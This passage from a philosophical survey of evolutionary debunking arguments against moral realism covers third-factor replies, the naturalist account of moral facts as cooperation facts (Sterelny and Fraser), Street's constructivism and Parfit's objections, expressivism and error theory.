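Numbers, like non-natural moral facts, have no effect on anyone, yet few people doubt that seven is prime. Lutz traces the worry about morality to a problem that the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised about mathematics. At the time, many philosophers thought that a person knows a fact only if it has a suitable causal connection with her belief. If numbers cause nothing, this theory would make mathematical knowledge impossible.

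Alvin Goldman's causal theory of knowledge soon needed exceptions. Someone who has just switched on a kettle knows that it will boil, though the future boiling cannot have caused her belief. Goldman answered that an indirect connection is enough, since switching on the kettle caused both the belief and the boiling. Third-factor explanations of moral knowledge have the same form. Goldman also exempted knowledge that does not rest on observation, which would include mathematics and basic moral knowledge, if there is any.

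Hartry Field therefore dropped the causal theory and asked realists about mathematics to explain why mathematical beliefs are reliable, which is the worry that the notebook of temperatures illustrated. Lutz argues that this version of the challenge is a complaint that realism leaves a pattern unexplained, and is not really about knowledge. Critics similarly complain that non-naturalists cannot explain why two acts never differ morally unless they also differ in some natural way. Lutz thinks non-naturalists face a more serious problem. In his view, knowing something does require, roughly, believing it *because* it is so, and beliefs about non-natural moral facts cannot meet that condition.

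Shafer-Landau takes the comparison as grounds for hope. We know without experiment that nothing can be red all over and green all over. If we recognise basic moral truths with the same ability, its good record elsewhere is independent evidence that it works in morality. He admits that nobody has yet shown that it is the same ability. One reason to doubt it is that people who understand colour words agree about red and green, whereas people in Los Angeles and on Yasawa disagree about how much intentions matter.

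Shafer-Landau also points out that debunkers agree that many moral beliefs start out highly credible, so their argument needs premises that are more than merely possible. The premise that selection thoroughly shaped moral judgement does not meet that standard. An inherited leaning leaves room for thought, unlike a belief about Napoleon implanted by a pill. In the American South before the Civil War, some people brought up to accept slavery came to oppose it, and he sees no reason to think that evolved leanings are harder to overcome than cultural ones.

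Street would answer that the abolitionists had to rely on other values, which selection had also influenced. Shafer-Landau accepts that reflection would not help if every value were tainted. But debunkers then have to show that every value is tainted, and the earlier discussion of concern for strangers suggests that they have not done so.

He has some sympathy for a further reply, which he developed with Terence Cuneo. They argue that certain moral claims help fix what moral words mean. On this view, someone who sees nothing at all wrong with genocide is talking about something other than wrongness, rather than making a mistake about it. If so, a debunker cannot set these claims aside and still be discussing morality. However, the bees could have their own word that applies to sparing one's brothers, and take it as seriously as we take wrongness. The argument would show that their word does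 not mean "wrong", but not why anyone should live by our concept rather than theirs.

### Facts about cooperation

*Darwinian Normative Skepticism* distinguishes selecting things that have a trait from selecting them *for* that trait, which separates third-factor replies from those of many naturalists. If a sieve lets through only small beads, and all the small beads happen to be red, it selects red beads, but it selects them *for* being small. Similarly, in Enoch's explanation, true moral beliefs spread because of something that happened to go with truth. Naturalists can say that selection favoured moral beliefs for being true, provided that moral facts are natural facts that our ancestors benefited from noticing.

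Naturalists hold that moral truths are natural facts, and facts about cooperation are the obvious candidates. *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon, 2024) presents the evolution of our moral instincts as a prominent challenge to realism. Debunkers usually hold that those instincts spread because they helped people cooperate. A naturalist can accept this history and use it to explain how people came to recognise moral truths.

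In *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp defends a "society-centered" theory, on which the correct moral code for a society is, roughly, the one that would best help it meet its needs. Maler, in *Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, explains that Copp uses this theory against Street by arguing that codes developed in social life tend to promote peace, stability and cooperation, which a correct code would also promote. Street answers that Copp is relying on an evolved mind when he decides that morality is about peace and stability; a species that evolved differently, such as bees, might be just as confident that morality is about the hive.

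Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, make a more detailed case. Some sets of norms let people cooperate much more profitably than others, and this does not depend on anyone's opinion. People who recognised the better norms became attractive partners and could make plans that relied on others to respect property or share work. Sterelny and Fraser identify moral truths with the rules in the best or nearly the best sets, as measured by large and "appropriately distributed" gains from cooperation. Biologists already need facts about which norms support cooperation to explain how moral thinking evolved, so Street cannot object that this account requires extra facts.

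They claim only a partial vindication and compare morality with ancient astronomy. Around AD 200, people in the Mediterranean were wrong about most general facts about the sky, and they counted the sun and moon as planets. Yet they could recognise stars and follow the seasons well enough to navigate and keep calendars. If the length of the day had been related to the seasons in some other way, they would have noticed. Beliefs about witches did not track any comparable facts. The food taboos of some Amazonian peoples fall in between. These peoples forbid pregnant women to eat certain predatory fish, which do contain toxins, but they could not necessarily recognise the same toxins in another food.

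Sterelny and Fraser think moral judgement is more like the astronomy, because people adjust it to many different social situations. They also think its other functions, such as marking who belongs to the group, have made it a less accurate guide to cooperation.

Cooperation can be both successful and cruel. The crew of a slave ship could cooperate extremely well, sharing the work and the profits fairly, keeping their promises and looking after their sick. If moral facts are facts about what makes cooperation succeed, it is unclear why the crew are doing anything wrong.

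Whether the gains are "appropriately distributed" when the people in the hold get nothing depends on what the phrase means. It could mean whatever distribution keeps cooperation going, but that would not reliably condemn the slave trade, which kept going for centuries. It could also mean a *fair* distribution among everyone affected. This does condemn the slave trade, but it is a moral standard, which a biologist studying cooperation would not need. Sterelny and Fraser link the two meanings by saying that fair arrangements tend to be stable and to suit most people reasonably well. That gives most people a reason to prefer fairness, but it gives none to a ruling group that feels secure.

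A naturalist could avoid the difficulty by identifying wrongness with causing suffering, which would cover both the people in the hold and the rat in the restrainer. But there was little selective pressure on people to keep track of suffering in general, as opposed to the suffering of those they depended on. Naturalists therefore face a trade-off, because the facts people plausibly evolved to track do not fully match what they mean by right and wrong, and facts that match better are less likely to be ones they evolved to track.

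A further objection, from the blog Evolving Thoughts, is that although cooperation benefits social animals, this is a fact about means to an end, whereas people who say that murder is wrong are not giving advice about how to prosper. Sterelny and Fraser partly anticipate this. They think evolution made people care about moral rules for their own sake, so that people are motivated to follow the rules even when breaking one would benefit them. This explains why morality feels like more than advice, but it does not show that someone who lacks the feeling has any reason to obey.

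### Constructivism

Constructivists hold that moral truth depends on our values, rather than the reverse. On Street's version, the truth about value for any person is whatever follows from that person's values once they are consistent, so there is no match between our values and independent truths to explain.

Much of ordinary moral talk still makes sense. Moral claims can be true, people can argue about them, and a person can be wrong about what she ought to do. A father who wants his children to grow up honest but teaches them to lie to the ticket inspector has made a mistake by his own standards.

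Vavova disagrees that only realists have to worry. Her version of the debunking argument doesn't mention realism, and anyone who thinks morality is about more than fitness accepts Gap. Katzke replies that the argument also needs the premise that selection was a *bad* influence on moral beliefs. Selection can lead people away from the moral truth only if that truth is independent of the attitudes selection shaped, and Street denies that it is. This reply works for Street's theory, but a constructivist who builds a substantial ideal such as fairness into the theory is more vulnerable to debunking because, as Shafer-Landau points out, evolution may have influenced which ideals people find attractive.

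Street avoids this problem by requiring little more than consistency, but this leaves her few grounds for criticizing someone whose values are consistent and horrible. In an exchange with Parfit that Katzke describes, Street accepts that an imagined Caligula who values torturing people above everything else has most reason to torture them. She adds that hardly any real people are like him, and the rest of us presumably have reason to stop him. On her view, Darwin's bees would also have reason to kill their brothers.

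Parfit thought that this amounts to nihilism. He argued that calling God's existence "true for" believers does not say that it is true at all, and that the same goes for "true for Caligula". Katzke answers that a value can still be mistaken relative to a person's other values. He adds that if every possible agent had to accept a certain value, as Korsgaard tries to show, then being true for all agents might count as truth. That would be a good answer to the Caligula case, but it depends on an argument that Street herself does not accept.

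Parfit also asked whether Street's theory applies to itself. If it is true whatever anyone thinks, there is at least one independent truth about reasons, and she has to explain how an evolved mind found it. If it is true only for people whose values imply it, realism may be true for a committed realist. Street chooses the second answer. Katzke suggests that she can soften this answer by arguing that realism contradicts itself, so that nobody's consistent beliefs imply realism. He concedes that Gabe the Social Darwinist might be an exception.

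### Expressivism and error theory

Expressivists can accept almost any history of moral feeling. In their view, a speaker who says "It was wrong to shut the rat in" is voicing disapproval, so selection only had to produce creatures that disapprove of things and find it useful to tell each other so. Sterelny and Fraser note that some signals, such as those dancers use to keep in step, help people without describing anything. They accept that the more moral talk evolved to coordinate people in this way, the more plausible expressivism and similar theories become.

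Expressivism faces a difficulty because people talk as if they were doing more than voicing disapproval. They say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Simon Blackburn, a leading expressivist, interprets this remark as expressing a further moral attitude, in which the speaker disapproves of cruelty even in an imagined world where people like it. He calls his project quasi-realism because he hopes to justify talking as realists do without believing in the moral facts they accept.

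Conditional sentences are harder for expressivists to explain. Someone can say "If it was wrong to shut the rat in, the university should have stopped the experiment" without disapproving of anything, so the word "wrong" must have some other function there. Expressivists have proposed several explanations, but none is generally accepted. Street has also argued that if quasi-realists end up saying that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, they face the same question as realists about why evolved attitudes should match those truths.

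Error theorists read moral claims as statements of fact and conclude that they are false. They deny both that torture is wrong and that it is morally permissible, because they don't believe in moral prohibitions or permissions. They can still hate torture and vote to ban it, but they cannot consistently say that a torturer has violated a moral duty.

Religion has given debunkers an influential model. Belief in watchful gods may have spread because it made people behave, whether or not such gods exist. Sterelny and Fraser think the comparison with morality fails, because belief in such gods affects conduct only while people do not know that this is its function, but people are partly aware that morality helps them live together and still care about it.

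If moral beliefs lose their justification, people must still decide what to do with them. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, a summary of a doctoral dissertation on debunking, raises this question. Some error theorists would abandon moral beliefs, while others would keep them because they are useful. Joyce once recommended a middle course called fictionalism, in which people keep talking and thinking in moral terms, as if in a story, without believing what they say. On his own account, though, belief in duty was useful to our ancestors because it held firm when they were tired or tempted. People who know that duty is a fiction may find it easiest to disregard when keeping a promise requires a sacrifice.
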